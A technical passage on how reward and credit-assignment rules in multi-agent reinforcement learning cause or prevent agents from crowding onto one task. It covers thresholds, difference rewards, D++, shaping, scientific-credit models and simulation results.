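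This trap keeps a crowded team crowded, but it doesn't cause the crowding. An agent's presence at A matters only if the other three are all there, while its presence at B matters only if exactly one other agent is there. If everyone starts by choosing at random, the chance of the first is 4% and of the second 44%, so B and C look better than A and the team tends to spread out. A looks better only if each teammate goes there more than about 69% of the time and splits the rest evenly between B and C. A team could become crowded at A by training on it before B and C were available.

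*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten robots that is even harder to escape. Each robot chooses a, b or c. The team gets 1 if all ten choose a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and 0 otherwise. Once all ten robots choose a, no small change in their probabilities raises the expected reward, even if several robots change at once and in different directions. A learning method that improves by small steps therefore stays there.

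### When the first departure changes nothing

The drones' threshold of two per site keeps agents crowded in a different way. Four drones at one site score 1, while two pairs at separate sites score 2. The crowd is on a plateau because the score stays at 1 if only one drone leaves. It rises to 2 only when a second drone joins the first.

If each agent moves from the crowded site to the same empty site with probability δ, the expected reward is 1 + 6δ²(1−δ)². The slope of this curve is zero at δ = 0, so a method that follows the slope leaves a completely crowded team where it is. Even at δ = 0.01, the expected gain is only 0.0006. In the strict trap, by contrast, having each agent leave A 1% of the time lowers the expected reward by about 0.04.

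Agents can get off a plateau by exploring at random, since they aren't penalized for leaving. If each agent picks a site at random one time in ten and otherwise stays with the crowd, two of the four meet at another site in about one attempt in 100. At that exploration rate, an agent that moves to a given empty site earns the team about 0.06 more on average than if it had stayed. This advantage exists only because the other agents are exploring too, and it drops to 0.007 if they explore one time in a hundred. Many training methods reduce exploration over time, so a team that doesn't spread out early may never do so.

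Thresholds weaken learning in this way wherever the agents are. Trial-and-error learning compares scores, and below a threshold the scores are all the same. If a site needs three agents, an attempt with two there and an attempt with nobody there both return 0, though the first came much closer. Four agents choosing at random among four such sites score nothing in about 80% of attempts. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) use information theory to express the same point, that a reward which is the same whatever the team does carries zero information about anyone's behavior.

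### Independent learners and safe choices

Some rewards do draw agents into a crowd from a random start, because the crowded task is more forgiving of mistakes. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied independent learners, agents that each estimate the value of their own actions from the team reward and ignore what the others do. One of their test cases, the penalty game, has two agents with three actions each. If you relabel the second agent's actions, it becomes an allocation problem. Imagine that two robots can work in a wide hall or in either of two narrow shafts. The team scores:

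- 2 if both are in the hall
- 10 if there is one in each shaft
- 0 if one is in the hall and the other is in a shaft
- a negative number, k, if both enter the same shaft and jam

Early in training, each robot's partner chooses roughly at random. Against such a partner, going to the hall scores 0.67 on average and going to a shaft scores (10 + k)/3, so the hall looks better whenever k is below −8. As each robot starts to favor the hall, the hall becomes the right choice for the other, which strengthens both robots' preference for it. Claus and Boutilier conclude that with k = −100 the agents are virtually certain to settle for the outcome worth 2. They find an outcome worth 10 more often when the penalty is milder.

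Researchers now call this relative overgeneralization, a term that *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to work by Panait and colleagues in 2006. It occurs when the actions in a worse equilibrium score higher on average against an arbitrary partner than those in a better one. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through an example in which two agents get 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. A is the better choice only if the partner chooses it at least 40% of the time. Agents that pick among three actions at random choose A 33% of the time, so both learn to avoid it.

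In the climbing game, also from Claus and Boutilier, agents improve step by step and still stop short of the best outcome. Each agent gets 11 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 5 if both choose C, but −30 if one chooses A and the other B. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, calculate the first agent's average reward against a random partner: −6.33 for A, −5.67 for B and 1.67 for C. Both agents therefore start with C. As *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, one agent then finds that B does slightly better against C, and the other follows it to B. They stay there because if one tries A while the other chooses B, both get −30.

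The evidence on how often learners settle for a worse outcome is mixed. Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of each game with ordinary independent learners, which reached the best outcome in only 16% of trials of the climbing game but in 97% of trials of the penalty game with k = −100. Claus and Boutilier had expected almost certain failure at that penalty. The difference is probably due to exploration, which Matignon and colleagues tuned for each game by trial and error. They report that changing a single setting could turn success into failure. A severe penalty therefore makes the safe choice likely, but a designer can't predict the outcome from the reward alone.

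Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed each other's actions and learned a value for every combination. These agents learned that a better combination existed, but they still chose their own actions according to how their partner had been behaving. In a simple coordination game, they did only slightly better than agents that didn't observe their partner's actions. Claus and Boutilier also prove that, if exploration fades in the right way, both kinds of agent settle on some equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Leaving an equilibrium takes many exploratory moves close together, which becomes less likely as training goes on.

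Relative overgeneralization also affects newer methods. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that it holds back policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of agents' actions, in cooperative games with continuous actions. It can also affect methods that estimate a value for the team's joint action and then divide it among the agents. According to *Greedy based Value Representation for Optimal Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, these methods often restrict how the individual values can combine, which can give an agent the wrong credit and so cause relative overgeneralization.

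### Larger teams

In a larger team, it is harder for each agent to tell how its own choice affected the reward. With a threshold, an agent's presence at a site changes that site's reward only if the site is otherwise exactly one agent short. Suppose a site needs half the team and the other agents choose among four sites at random. The chance that one agent's presence at a given site changes the reward is 42% for a team of four, 2% for a team of 20, and about one in 11 million for a team of 100. A threshold set as a share of the team can therefore leave a large team with almost no differences in reward to learn from, at least until something else brings the agents together.

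Rewards without thresholds also make an agent's contribution harder to identify as the team grows, though more slowly. Radke and colleagues analyze teams whose members average their individual rewards. They prove that this average approaches a constant as the team grows, and conclude that an agent can learn less and less from it about its own actions. Summing the rewards doesn't remove the problem. If the agents' contributions are independent and similar in size, one agent's effect on the sum stays the same while the random variation from its teammates grows with the square root of their number. An agent in a team ten times as large therefore needs roughly ten times as many attempts to detect the same effect. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, prove a related result for policy-gradient methods. Counting the reward of a teammate that an agent doesn't influence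 adds noise to the agent's updates without changing their average.

Teammates' exploration adds to the difficulty. Matignon and colleagues note that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.1, this is 34% for four agents and 88% for 20. An allocation that needs every agent in its place can therefore look poor throughout training, even if it would score highest once exploration stopped.

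In Cleanup, one of Radke and colleagues' simulations, some agents have to clean a river so that apples grow for others to collect. In a team of four, the two cleaners divided the river between them. In a team of six, three agents became cleaners, and two of them tended to clean the same stretch. Reward per agent also fell, perhaps partly because more agents shared one orchard. Small teams did better than single agents, which Radke and colleagues explain with a second theorem. An agent working alone gets nothing while it cleans, whereas an agent with a teammate collecting apples gets a share of the harvest right away and learns that cleaning leads to reward.

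### Copies of one policy

Agents that share a policy can also have trouble spreading out. Suppose there are four equally good tasks, each needing only one agent, and four agents that all see the same thing. If their policy has no randomness, they all go to the same task. If it picks evenly at random, all four agents miss a given task with probability (3/4)⁴, so each task is covered with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%, and the agents cover 2.73 tasks on average. They cover all four in only 9% of attempts. With more agents and equally many tasks, the expected share of tasks covered falls toward 63%.

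Randomizing sometimes beats crowding by less, or not at all. If each site needs two agents, a shared policy that picks evenly among all four sites scores 1.05 on average, barely more than the 1 that crowding scores. Picking evenly between only two of the sites scores 1.375, still well below the 2 that separate policies can reach. In the example with ten robots, a shared policy that aims for the split of one and nine succeeds at most 39% of the time. Unless that split scores more than about 2.6 times what crowding does, crowding is the best shared policy, even though the robots could do better with different policies.

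Emmons and colleagues prove that when interchangeable agents all follow the same policy, and no small change to that shared policy raises the expected reward, the policy is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can raise the expected reward by changing alone. If one agent could do so by switching to some action, then making every agent slightly more likely to take that action would also raise the expected reward, because a small enough shift is far more likely to change exactly one agent's choice than two or more. That would contradict the assumption that no small shared change helps. Improving a team that has reached such a point therefore requires changing at least two agents, so retraining just one can't help.

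Their example has two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. Serving both groups scores 2 and serving only one scores 1. If the taxis must share a policy, the best one is for each to choose a group by coin toss, which scores 1.5 on average. While one taxi chooses this way, the other can't raise the average by changing its own policy. But if the first taxi starts to favor one group, the second scores more by favoring the other, so training the taxis separately can lead them to serve different groups. Emmons and colleagues also looked for the best shared policy in randomly generated games with two to five players. That policy was random in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on their size, which means that in those games the players could score more by changing their policies together, each in a different way.

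Agents that share a single policy can still spread out if each agent's identity number is one of the policy's inputs. The same network can then send agent 1 to task 1, agent 2 to task 2 and so on, covering all four tasks. Observations can also separate the agents if their views differ, for instance if each sees that it is closest to a different site. But observations can't distinguish four agents that start at the same point and see the same scene. Amir and colleagues found in simulation that agents with identical networks could take on different roles once they could sense one another.

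Separate policies can fail in a similar way if the agents update them at the same time. Kuba and colleagues give an example in which two agents each change their policy in a direction that would raise the reward if the other's policy stayed fixed, but the two changes together lower it. Four drones crowded at one site and rewarded with the sum of √s_j could make a similar mistake. Any one of them could raise the score from 2 to 2.73 by moving alone to an empty site. If all four moved to the same empty site at once, they would be crowded again and the score would still be 2.

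### When agents split a task's value

Some designs give each agent a share of the value of its own task instead of giving everyone the team's total. *Choose Your Battles* models cooperative task allocation this way, with agents moving to whichever task gives them the larger share. Suppose task A is worth 3, task B is worth 1.4, one agent can complete either alone, and agents on the same task split its value equally. Two agents would score 4.4 in total by doing one task each. But both choose A, because half of 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1.4, so B goes undone and the total is 3.

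Better coordination wouldn't help here, because A is the better choice for each agent whatever the other does, so even a team that started spread out would crowd onto A. The second agent at A receives 1.5 although it adds nothing to the total. *Choose Your Battles* treats an agent's share as its marginal contribution (what it adds to the task), but an equal share matches the marginal contribution only when value grows in proportion to the number of agents. With diminishing returns, the share is larger than the contribution. For example, if a site with s drones is worth √s, the second drone adds 0.41 and would receive 0.71.

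Larger teams can lose a larger fraction of the total. If four agents face one task worth 4 and three tasks worth slightly less than 1 each, they all choose the first and earn 4, when they could have earned almost 7 by taking one task each. In the same setup with N agents, the team earns N instead of nearly 2N − 1, so the fraction lost approaches half as N grows.

The effect is often smaller than this. Zhao and Li simulated a game in which neighboring agents that choose the same resource split its value. Crediting each agent with its neighbors' rewards as well as its own made little difference to the team's total. Their explanation is that an agent joining a crowded resource already bears part of the loss, since its own share gets smaller. With two agents and two tasks, that loss is enough to make them choose different tasks whenever the lesser task is worth more than half as much as the better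 one.

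## Theory: which reward rules prevent crowding

To prevent crowding, a designer can change the formula that scores the team, or keep the formula and change how much credit each agent gets for the result. Only a new formula can change which allocation scores highest. A new credit rule helps when spreading out across tasks already scores highest but the agents don't find it, or when they pursue their own credit instead of the team's total.

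### Diminishing returns in the team reward

The simplest remedy is to make each additional agent on a task add less to the reward. If the reward is Σh(s_j), where s_j is the number of agents on task j and h is the same strictly concave curve for every task, an even spread scores highest. This rule also prevents agents from getting stuck in a crowd. When one task has at least two more agents than another, moving an agent from the fuller task to the emptier one always raises the reward, because the move adds more at the new task than it removes from the old one. The agents can therefore settle only where the task totals differ by at most one.

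To prevent crowding, the curve has to apply to effort rather than to a pass-or-fail result. Suppose a site scores 1 when all four drones are there and 0 otherwise. Taking the square root of each site's score changes nothing, because the square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. Sending all four drones to one site is still the only allocation that scores anything.

When some tasks are worth more than others, the rate at which returns diminish also matters. Suppose site A is worth twice as much as site B, and agents can split their effort. The best plan puts four times as much effort into A as into B if the reward is 2√s_A + √s_B, but only twice as much if it is 2·ln s_A + ln s_B. Neither formula leads to crowding, but if the designer's real values follow the square root, the logarithm would spread effort too evenly. A bonus for parallel work or a formula found by automated search also changes the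 team reward, so a designer has to check which allocation scores highest under each.

The extreme case is to reward only the minimum over tasks, the smallest s_j. Four drones at four sites then score 1 if they cover every site and 0 otherwise. Spreading out is the only optimal allocation, but covering three sites scores the same as covering one, so the drones get no reward for partial progress and crowding is still an equilibrium. The minimum also fails to distinguish between allocations if one site is out of reach, or if there are five sites and each drone can visit only one, because every allocation then scores 0. If one site is much harder than the others, the minimum directs effort there however little the site is worth.

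### Partial credit and caps

A designer may prefer to soften a threshold rather than replace it. The table compares a threshold of four drones with three softer rules. Each column shows the total score across the four sites.

| Drones at the four sites | Threshold of 4 | Partial credit, min(s, 4)/4 | Cap at 2, min(s, 2)/2 | Square root, √s/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (spreading) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
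| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.71 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.37 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 (crowding) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under partial credit, each drone adds a quarter of a point wherever it goes, so the total is always 1. Leaving the crowd no longer lowers the score, but it doesn't raise it either, so where the team ends up depends on how it learns. Only the square root, which is strictly concave, makes spreading out the single best allocation. Adding a small multiple of √s to the partial credit would have the same effect, although noise in the score could hide a very small difference.

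A cap stops the reward for a task from increasing once the task has a set number of agents. With a cap of two, the third and fourth drones at a site add nothing, so crowding gives a lower reward than any allocation that uses them elsewhere. All allocations within the cap give the same reward, so the drones may work singly or in pairs. With a cap of one, the reward is the number of sites covered, and it is highest only when each drone is at a different site. Lowering the threshold from four to one gives this same reward.

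Jang, Shin and Tsourdos (2017), in *Anonymous Hedonic Game for Task Allocation in a Large-Scale Multiple Agent System*, use a softer cap in some of their simulations. Each task has a desired number of agents d, and its reward is proportional to (s/d)·e^(1−s/d), which rises until s = d and then falls. With d = 2, one drone at a site earns 0.82, two together earn 1 and four together earn 0.74. This rule doesn't guarantee groups of size d. Four drones at four such sites earn 3.30 by spreading out and only 2 by forming two pairs, because the first drone at a site earns most of the site's reward. Jang and colleagues avoid this by choosing desired numbers that add up to roughly the size of the team.

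### When a task really needs several agents

All of these rules can spread a team across too many tasks. Suppose six rovers face six sites, and a site is worth 1 if at least three rovers observe it and nothing otherwise. The team does best by forming two groups of three, for a total value of 2. A reward of Σ√s_j would give 6 for sending one rover to each site, which accomplishes nothing, and only 3.46 for the two useful groups. Partial credit of min(s_j, 3)/3 per site would give 2 in both cases.

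A better reward for this job is min(s, 3)²/9 per site, where s is the number of rovers at the site. The total reward is 0.67 for six single rovers, 1.33 for three pairs, 1 for six rovers at one site and 2 for two groups of three. From every allocation except two groups of three, at least one rover can raise the reward by moving on its own, so the team can't get stuck in a worse allocation. Each rover that joins a site adds more than the one before until the site has the three it needs, which brings rovers together. Any extra rovers add nothing there, which sends them elsewhere.

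The same formula would be a mistake for the four survey drones, whose work has diminishing returns from the start. It would give the highest score, 1.11, to placing three drones at one site and one at another, and the lowest, 0.44, to spreading them out fully. A designer therefore has to know how many agents a task needs before choosing the curve.

### Difference rewards

Some methods leave the team reward alone and give each agent a clearer view of its own effect on it. The best known is the difference reward, which *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) credits to a 1999 paper by David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer. If G is the team reward, agent i receives

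D_i = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, without agent i).

Suppose G is the number of sites covered. If all four drones are at one site, each gets a difference reward of 0, because the other three would cover the site without it. A drone that moves to an empty site gets 1. Redundant drones therefore have a reason to leave a covered site.

The drones had the same reason under the shared reward, which also rises by 1 when a drone moves to an empty site. The second term in the formula doesn't depend on what agent i does, so when agent i alone changes its behavior, D_i changes by exactly as much as G. The difference reward removes noise from the other agents. If 100 agents choose among 100 sites at random, the number of sites covered has a standard deviation of about 3, while each agent's own contribution, which the difference reward measures directly, is either 0 or 1.

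Difference rewards can improve performance substantially. In the wildfire benchmark, agents work together to suppress a simulated fire, and lower burn scores are better. Agents trained on difference rewards had a final burn score of 20.9%, compared with 26.6% for agents trained on the shared reward.

But difference rewards can't correct a team reward that favors crowding, even though they give each drone a clearer signal. If G is the largest s_j and the drones start out spread, each has a difference reward of 0, because removing any one of them leaves the maximum at 1. A drone that joins another raises the maximum to 2 and gets 1. Once all four are together, each gets 1 for staying and would get 0 for leaving.

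*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to teams of language models by comparing the team's result with the result after removing one agent. It describes this as redistributing credit while keeping the task outcome fixed, so any fault in how the designer scores the outcome remains.

Difference rewards also leave every equilibrium in place. Each agent's own reward rises and falls with G, so if no agent gains by switching tasks on its own under the shared reward, none does under difference rewards. In the earlier example, where task A needs all four agents and tasks B and C need two each, an agent gets a difference reward of 1 for staying at A with the other three and 0 if it alone leaves.

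Computing a difference reward takes extra work because the designer needs the score for something that didn't happen. The wildfire benchmark gets this score by replaying a step of the simulation without the agent's action. Such a replay isn't always possible, and *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) points out that difference rewards can be impractical because they require knowledge of the system's state.

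Many methods learn to estimate the missing score instead, but the estimate must account for agents who matter only in combination. *COSAC* (2026) tests this with two agents who get +1 if their choices are both odd or both even, and −1 otherwise. A model that adds up a separate term for each agent explained 18% of the variation in rewards it hadn't been fitted to. Adding terms for pairs of agents raised this to 64%. A task that needs three particular agents would require terms for groups of three, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with team size.

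### Hypothetical partners

Thresholds often reduce difference rewards to zero, because one agent's presence rarely determines whether a site reaches its threshold. If a site needs three rovers, each rover there gets a non-zero difference reward only when exactly three are present. Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer note in *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems* that difference rewards work very well when agents can complete tasks separately, but work poorly when several agents have to find the right action at the same time.

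The D++ method, from Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, restores a signal by adding imaginary partners. It asks how much the team reward would rise if n more copies of agent i were present, and divides the increase by n:

D++(i, n) = [G(with n more copies of agent i) − G] / n.

The method adds imaginary copies of the agent until the result is no longer zero, then gives the agent the higher of D_i and D++. At a site that needs three rovers, a single rover needs two copies and gets ½. With two rovers there, each needs one copy and gets 1, and with three, each gets an ordinary difference reward of 1. A rover therefore earns something for reaching a useful site before the others arrive.

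Adding an imaginary partner to the reward calculation gets the drones off the earlier plateau, where all four share one site and a site scores 1 once two drones are there. A drone that leaves for an empty site would get 0 under the ordinary difference reward. With one imaginary partner it would complete the site, so it gets 1, while a drone that stays gets 0.

One weakness of the method is that the next drone to leave gets 1 whether it joins the first drone and completes the second site or waits alone at a third site for a partner. Four drones at four separate sites would each get 1 while the team scored nothing, and no drone could get more by joining another. Making the reward for imaginary partners slightly smaller, say 0.9, would fix this, because completing a site would then earn more than waiting.

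However, that discount makes it harder to escape the stricter trap, where task A needs all four agents. With full credit for imaginary partners, an agent gets 1 whether it stays at A or leaves to wait at B, so it loses nothing by leaving. With the discount, it still gets 1 for staying but only 0.9 for leaving.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 simulated robots and sites that needed three or six observers. It did better than both the team reward and difference rewards. In their tests, the score also depended on how close the robots came to a site, so exact ties like these should have been rarer.

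Imaginary copies of an agent also don't work as partners when a site needs different types of agent. For example, three camera rovers can't complete a site that needs a camera, a drill and a radio relay. In Dixit and colleagues' method, each agent learns which types of partner tend to produce a reward. This improved results by more than 40% compared with choosing the types at random.

### Potential-based shaping

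Another common way to help agents learn is to pay them for progress along the way. Potential-based shaping does this without changing which behavior scores best. The designer gives every situation x a number Φ(x), its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. Whenever the team moves from situation x to situation x′, it gets an extra reward of

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that learning gives to a reward one step later. When these extra rewards are added up over an episode with the same discounting, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(starting situation) is left. That amount is the same whatever the agents do, so it can't change how their behaviors rank. It can't change the equilibria either, because an agent that changes its behavior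 alone also gets the same total from shaping as before.

For this reason, shaping can't fix a reward that is highest for crowding. Suppose the team reward is the largest s_j, future rewards count in full (γ = 1), and the designer sets the potential to 10 per occupied site. The drones start at their base, with a potential of 0. If they spread out, they get 40 extra points when they arrive and lose 40 when the episode ends. If they crowd, they get 10 and lose 10. The totals are still 1 for spreading and 4 for crowding.

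If the designer leaves out the final deduction, the totals become 41 and 14, and spreading has the higher total. But the extra reward is then a new team reward for covering sites, not potential-based shaping, and the designer has to check it like any other team reward.

Shaping is useful when the team reward is correct but too rare to learn from. The two rovers in the earlier example needed a reward for approaching sites, but a plain bonus for closeness led the first rover to the wrong site. In potential-based form, the bonus would have canceled out by the end of the episode, and the correct allocation would still have earned the most reward, though the rovers might have taken a long time to find it.

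### Prizes and the division of scientific labor

Philosophers of science have studied a version of the crowding problem in which people pursue their own credit. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and can either use X-ray photographs or build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so if each chemist picks the better method, nobody is left to succeed by building models.

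Kitcher then supposes that the chemists only want to win a prize, and that everyone who used the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. If n of the N chemists use method 1, and p_1(n) is the probability that it succeeds, each of them wins with probability p_1(n)/n. A chemist gains by switching to method 2 if

p_2(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p_1(n)/n.

As a method becomes more crowded, each chemist's share of the chance shrinks, and the less promising method becomes more attractive. One of Kitcher's curves has diminishing returns. With n workers, a method's chance of success is p(n) = p·(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is its best possible chance and k sets how quickly extra workers raise the chance. With ten chemists, k = 1, and best possible chances of 50% and 30%, six chemists settle on the first method and four on the second. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both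 succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the methods' chances, or 79.3%. The best split, five and five, gives 79.5%, while putting all ten on the first method gives 50%.

Prizes work less well if a method needs a critical mass of workers. In Kitcher's second curve, a method's chance of success rises slowly, then faster, and levels off once a fraction k of the community is using it. With 20 chemists, the same maximum chances of success and k = 0.3, six chemists are enough for a method to reach its maximum. If all 20 use the first method, each has a 2.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches alone has a 2.2% chance, so nobody switches, although an even split would raise the community's chance of success from 50% to 80%. Two chemists who switch together would each have a 3.9% chance, and others would then gain by following them.

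Kitcher's remedy is to let people move in groups. If a laboratory director can switch the whole laboratory to a new method, the method may reach critical mass at once, with real partners doing the work rather than the imaginary partners of D++.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, uses a similar argument to explain why science gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first. According to Schneider and Rubin's summary in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, this priority rule bases credit only on achievement, not on effort or talent, and counts only the first discovery as an achievement. A scientist must therefore weigh the chance that a project succeeds against the chance that someone else working on it makes the discovery first, which makes crowded projects less attractive. Strevens argues that the rule is especially suitable when a second success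 would add little for society. The rule would suit the survey drones poorly, because a second drone at a site still adds 0.41.

Strevens also considers a scheme called Marge, which rewards each scientist according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. This is essentially a difference reward. In the example with ten chemists and diminishing returns, it would produce the best split, with five chemists on each project.

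These results assume that scientists know how many others are working on each project and how likely each project is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested the first assumption by simulating 500 scientists who were rewarded under Marge and could see only colleagues within a certain radius. The two projects were equally valuable, but one was harder and needed more scientists. At a radius of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone else, and most worked on the harder project, as they should have. At a radius of 12 or less, most chose the easier one, and below 7, all of them did. A scientist who sees only a few colleagues underestimates how crowded the easier project is, and so overestimates what one more person would add to it.

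Schneider and Rubin question another assumption, that credit goes to the person who made the discovery first. They describe cases in which credit went to whoever the community happened to associate with the discovery. The priority rule can guide people's choices only if they expect others to apply it correctly.

### Adjusting the credit for each project

Dividing a project's credit equally doesn't always spread people well enough. In the earlier example, two agents shared task A, worth 3, and ignored task B, worth 1.4. Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, show that giving projects more or less credit than they deserve can correct this. If task B earns 1.6 in credit, an agent working on it alone gets more than the 1.5 it would get from half of task A. One agent then does each task, and the total real value rises from 3 to 4.4. Any credit between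 1.5 and 6 for task B would work. Above 6, half the credit for B would be more than the full credit for A, so both agents would choose B.

Kleinberg and Oren also show that credit can stay in proportion to each project's importance if the researchers share it unequally. Suppose one of the two agents has priority and gets almost all the credit when both do task A. The other then gets almost nothing at A, so it moves to B to earn the full 1.4.

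Both mechanisms apply to interchangeable researchers who each succeed or fail independently, so extra people on a project bring diminishing returns. Whoever sets the credit for each project also needs to know how important and how difficult it is. In a student report, *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018) point out that computing such corrections requires central planning and that finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general.

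One proposal, a "scoop penalty", needs less central planning. Each researcher loses credit in proportion to a project's importance and the chance that someone else succeeds at it. In the example, if each agent at A loses 4% of the task's value because the other has also done it, its payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.38, and one of them moves to B. The penalty effectively caps the number of people per project, because joining brings a negative payoff once enough others are working on it.

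Carmon and colleagues also show that researchers can all crowd onto one project when they don't have to share credit. Suppose everyone who succeeds gets full credit, there are as many projects as researchers, and success is certain. If one project is worth slightly more than the others, everyone chooses it, so 50 researchers complete one project when they could have completed 50. Giving each researcher 90% of the credit when several succeed at the same project hardly helps, because everyone still chooses a project worth a little over 11% more than the rest.

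Changing the credit for a task with a threshold cannot attract the first agent to it. If task B needs two agents, one agent working alone cannot complete it and earns nothing, whether the credit for B is 1.6 or 160.

### How much crowding can cost

Under some conditions, agents that pursue their own credit are certain to achieve at least half of the best possible total. Carmon and colleagues use a standard version of this result, which requires three things:

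- Each agent adds less to the total when more agents are already at work.
- Each agent's credit is at least as large as what it adds to the total.
- The agents' credits add up to no more than the total.

Let W(x) be the total value of an equilibrium x, and W(y) the total value of the best allocation y. At the equilibrium, no agent would get more credit by switching to its task in y, so each agent's credit is at least the value it would add there. Because of diminishing returns, these added values sum to at least W(y) − W(x). The credits sum to at most W(x), so W(x) ≥ W(y) − W(x), and W(x) is therefore at least half of W(y).

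Equal shares satisfy the conditions when tasks have diminishing returns. The agents with tasks worth 3 and 1.4 get 68% of the best total, and the loss in the larger teams described earlier approaches one half, so the guarantee for equal shares can't be much stronger. Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović find in *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (2013) that people who contribute to several projects, such as question-and-answer forums, also come reasonably close to the best total if each project shares its value roughly in proportion to what each person adds.

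Rewarding each agent with exactly what it adds to the team's result does better still if the agents are interchangeable and each task has diminishing returns. The second agent at task A adds nothing, so it gets no reward and moves to B, and the team reaches 4.4 without any correction to the credits. If the agents differ, the team can still lose half of what it could achieve. Suppose one rover can reach two sites and another can reach only the first. If the more mobile rover is at the first site and the other is waiting at the base, neither can increase the number of sites covered by moving alone, although together they could cover both.

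Jang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for robots that choose tasks one at a time. It requires that when another robot joins a task, the payoff to each robot already there does not rise and the task's total payoff does not fall. N robots then reach at least half of the best total payoff after at most N(N + 1)/2 changes of task, which is ten changes for four robots.

Thresholds remove the guarantee because agents can add value together that none of them could add alone. Suppose there are 20 agents and ten sites, each worth 1 once two agents are there. If all 20 share one site, each gets 1/20 and would get nothing by moving to another site alone. The team's total reward stays at 1 when it could be 10. With more agents and sites, the team's share of the best possible total can be arbitrarily small.

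Jang and colleagues fix this by giving robots made-up credit for joining a task that doesn't yet have enough of them. The credit must be larger than anything a robot could get by joining a task that already has enough, and there must be enough robots to meet every task's requirement. The made-up credit weakens the guarantee because the robots are partly pursuing something that isn't real. If the total made-up credit equals the real value of their work, they are guaranteed only a quarter of the best total instead of half.

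Four drones can't fill all four sites if each site needs two. With made-up credit, each drone might wait at a different site for a partner that never comes. If the designer closes two of the sites, the drones have to pair up at the other two, because a third drone at either site would get more credit by moving to the one that still needs a drone.

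## Experiments with simulated teams

Amir and colleagues trained teams in simulation to test whether learning agents behave as the theorems predict. They began with a one-step game and then used environments where agents have to move around.

Amir and colleagues trained two teams under each reward, one in which every agent had its own neural network and one in which all the agents shared a network. The measured heterogeneity gain is the separate-network team's reward minus the shared-network team's reward at the end of training. Both teams learned with MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method. They ran each comparison several times with different random seeds, and the ± figures below are standard deviations across those runs.

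### The matrix game

In the matrix game, four agents each pick one of four tasks without observing anything, and all of them get the reward that the inner and outer aggregators produce. After 12 million plays with each of nine seeds, the measured gains were:

| | Inner minimum | Inner mean | Inner maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outer minimum** | 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| **Outer mean** | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
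| **Outer maximum** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every value matched the theory, with zero standard deviation, when the agents could not split their effort. When they could, the gain was 0.690 ± 0.026 for the minimum of maximums and 0.722 ± 0.002 for the mean of maximums, compared with a predicted 0.75 for both. The other seven gains were within 0.04 of the predicted zero.

A gain of exactly 0.75 in the table means that the shared network sent all four agents to the same task when Amir and colleagues scored it. A shared policy that picks tasks evenly at random covers 68% of them on average, so under the mean of maximums it would trail the separate networks by only 0.32. The positive gains therefore measure how much better spreading out is than crowding onto one task, and they overstate the disadvantage of sharing a policy if the agents can randomize.

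The zero gains are the best evidence about crowding. Under the maximum of means, a shared network that sends every agent to one task earns the full reward of 1. Since the gain was zero, the separate networks must have earned 1 too, which is possible only if all four agents chose the same task. This happened in all nine runs. The networks were independent, so the reward is the most likely reason the agents converged. A designer who valued the sum of √s_j, as in the drone example, would have rated each of these teams at 2 out of a possible 4.

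### Agents that are slow to crowd

With eight agents and eight tasks, two of the gains were negative. The maximum of minimums gave −0.75 ± 0.5 and the mean of minimums gave −0.094 ± 0.068, although the theory predicts zero for both. These rewards are nonzero only if all eight agents pick the same task, in which case the team gets 1 under the first and 0.125 under the second. Identical agents that don't randomize always do this. Teams with separate networks received only about a quarter of that reward on average, because most had not learned to pick the same task.

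Much of the difficulty is that agents choosing at random rarely all pick the same task. Eight agents choosing among eight tasks do so about once in 2.1 million plays, so they would get a reward about six times in 12 million plays. Four agents choosing among four tasks do so once in 64 plays.

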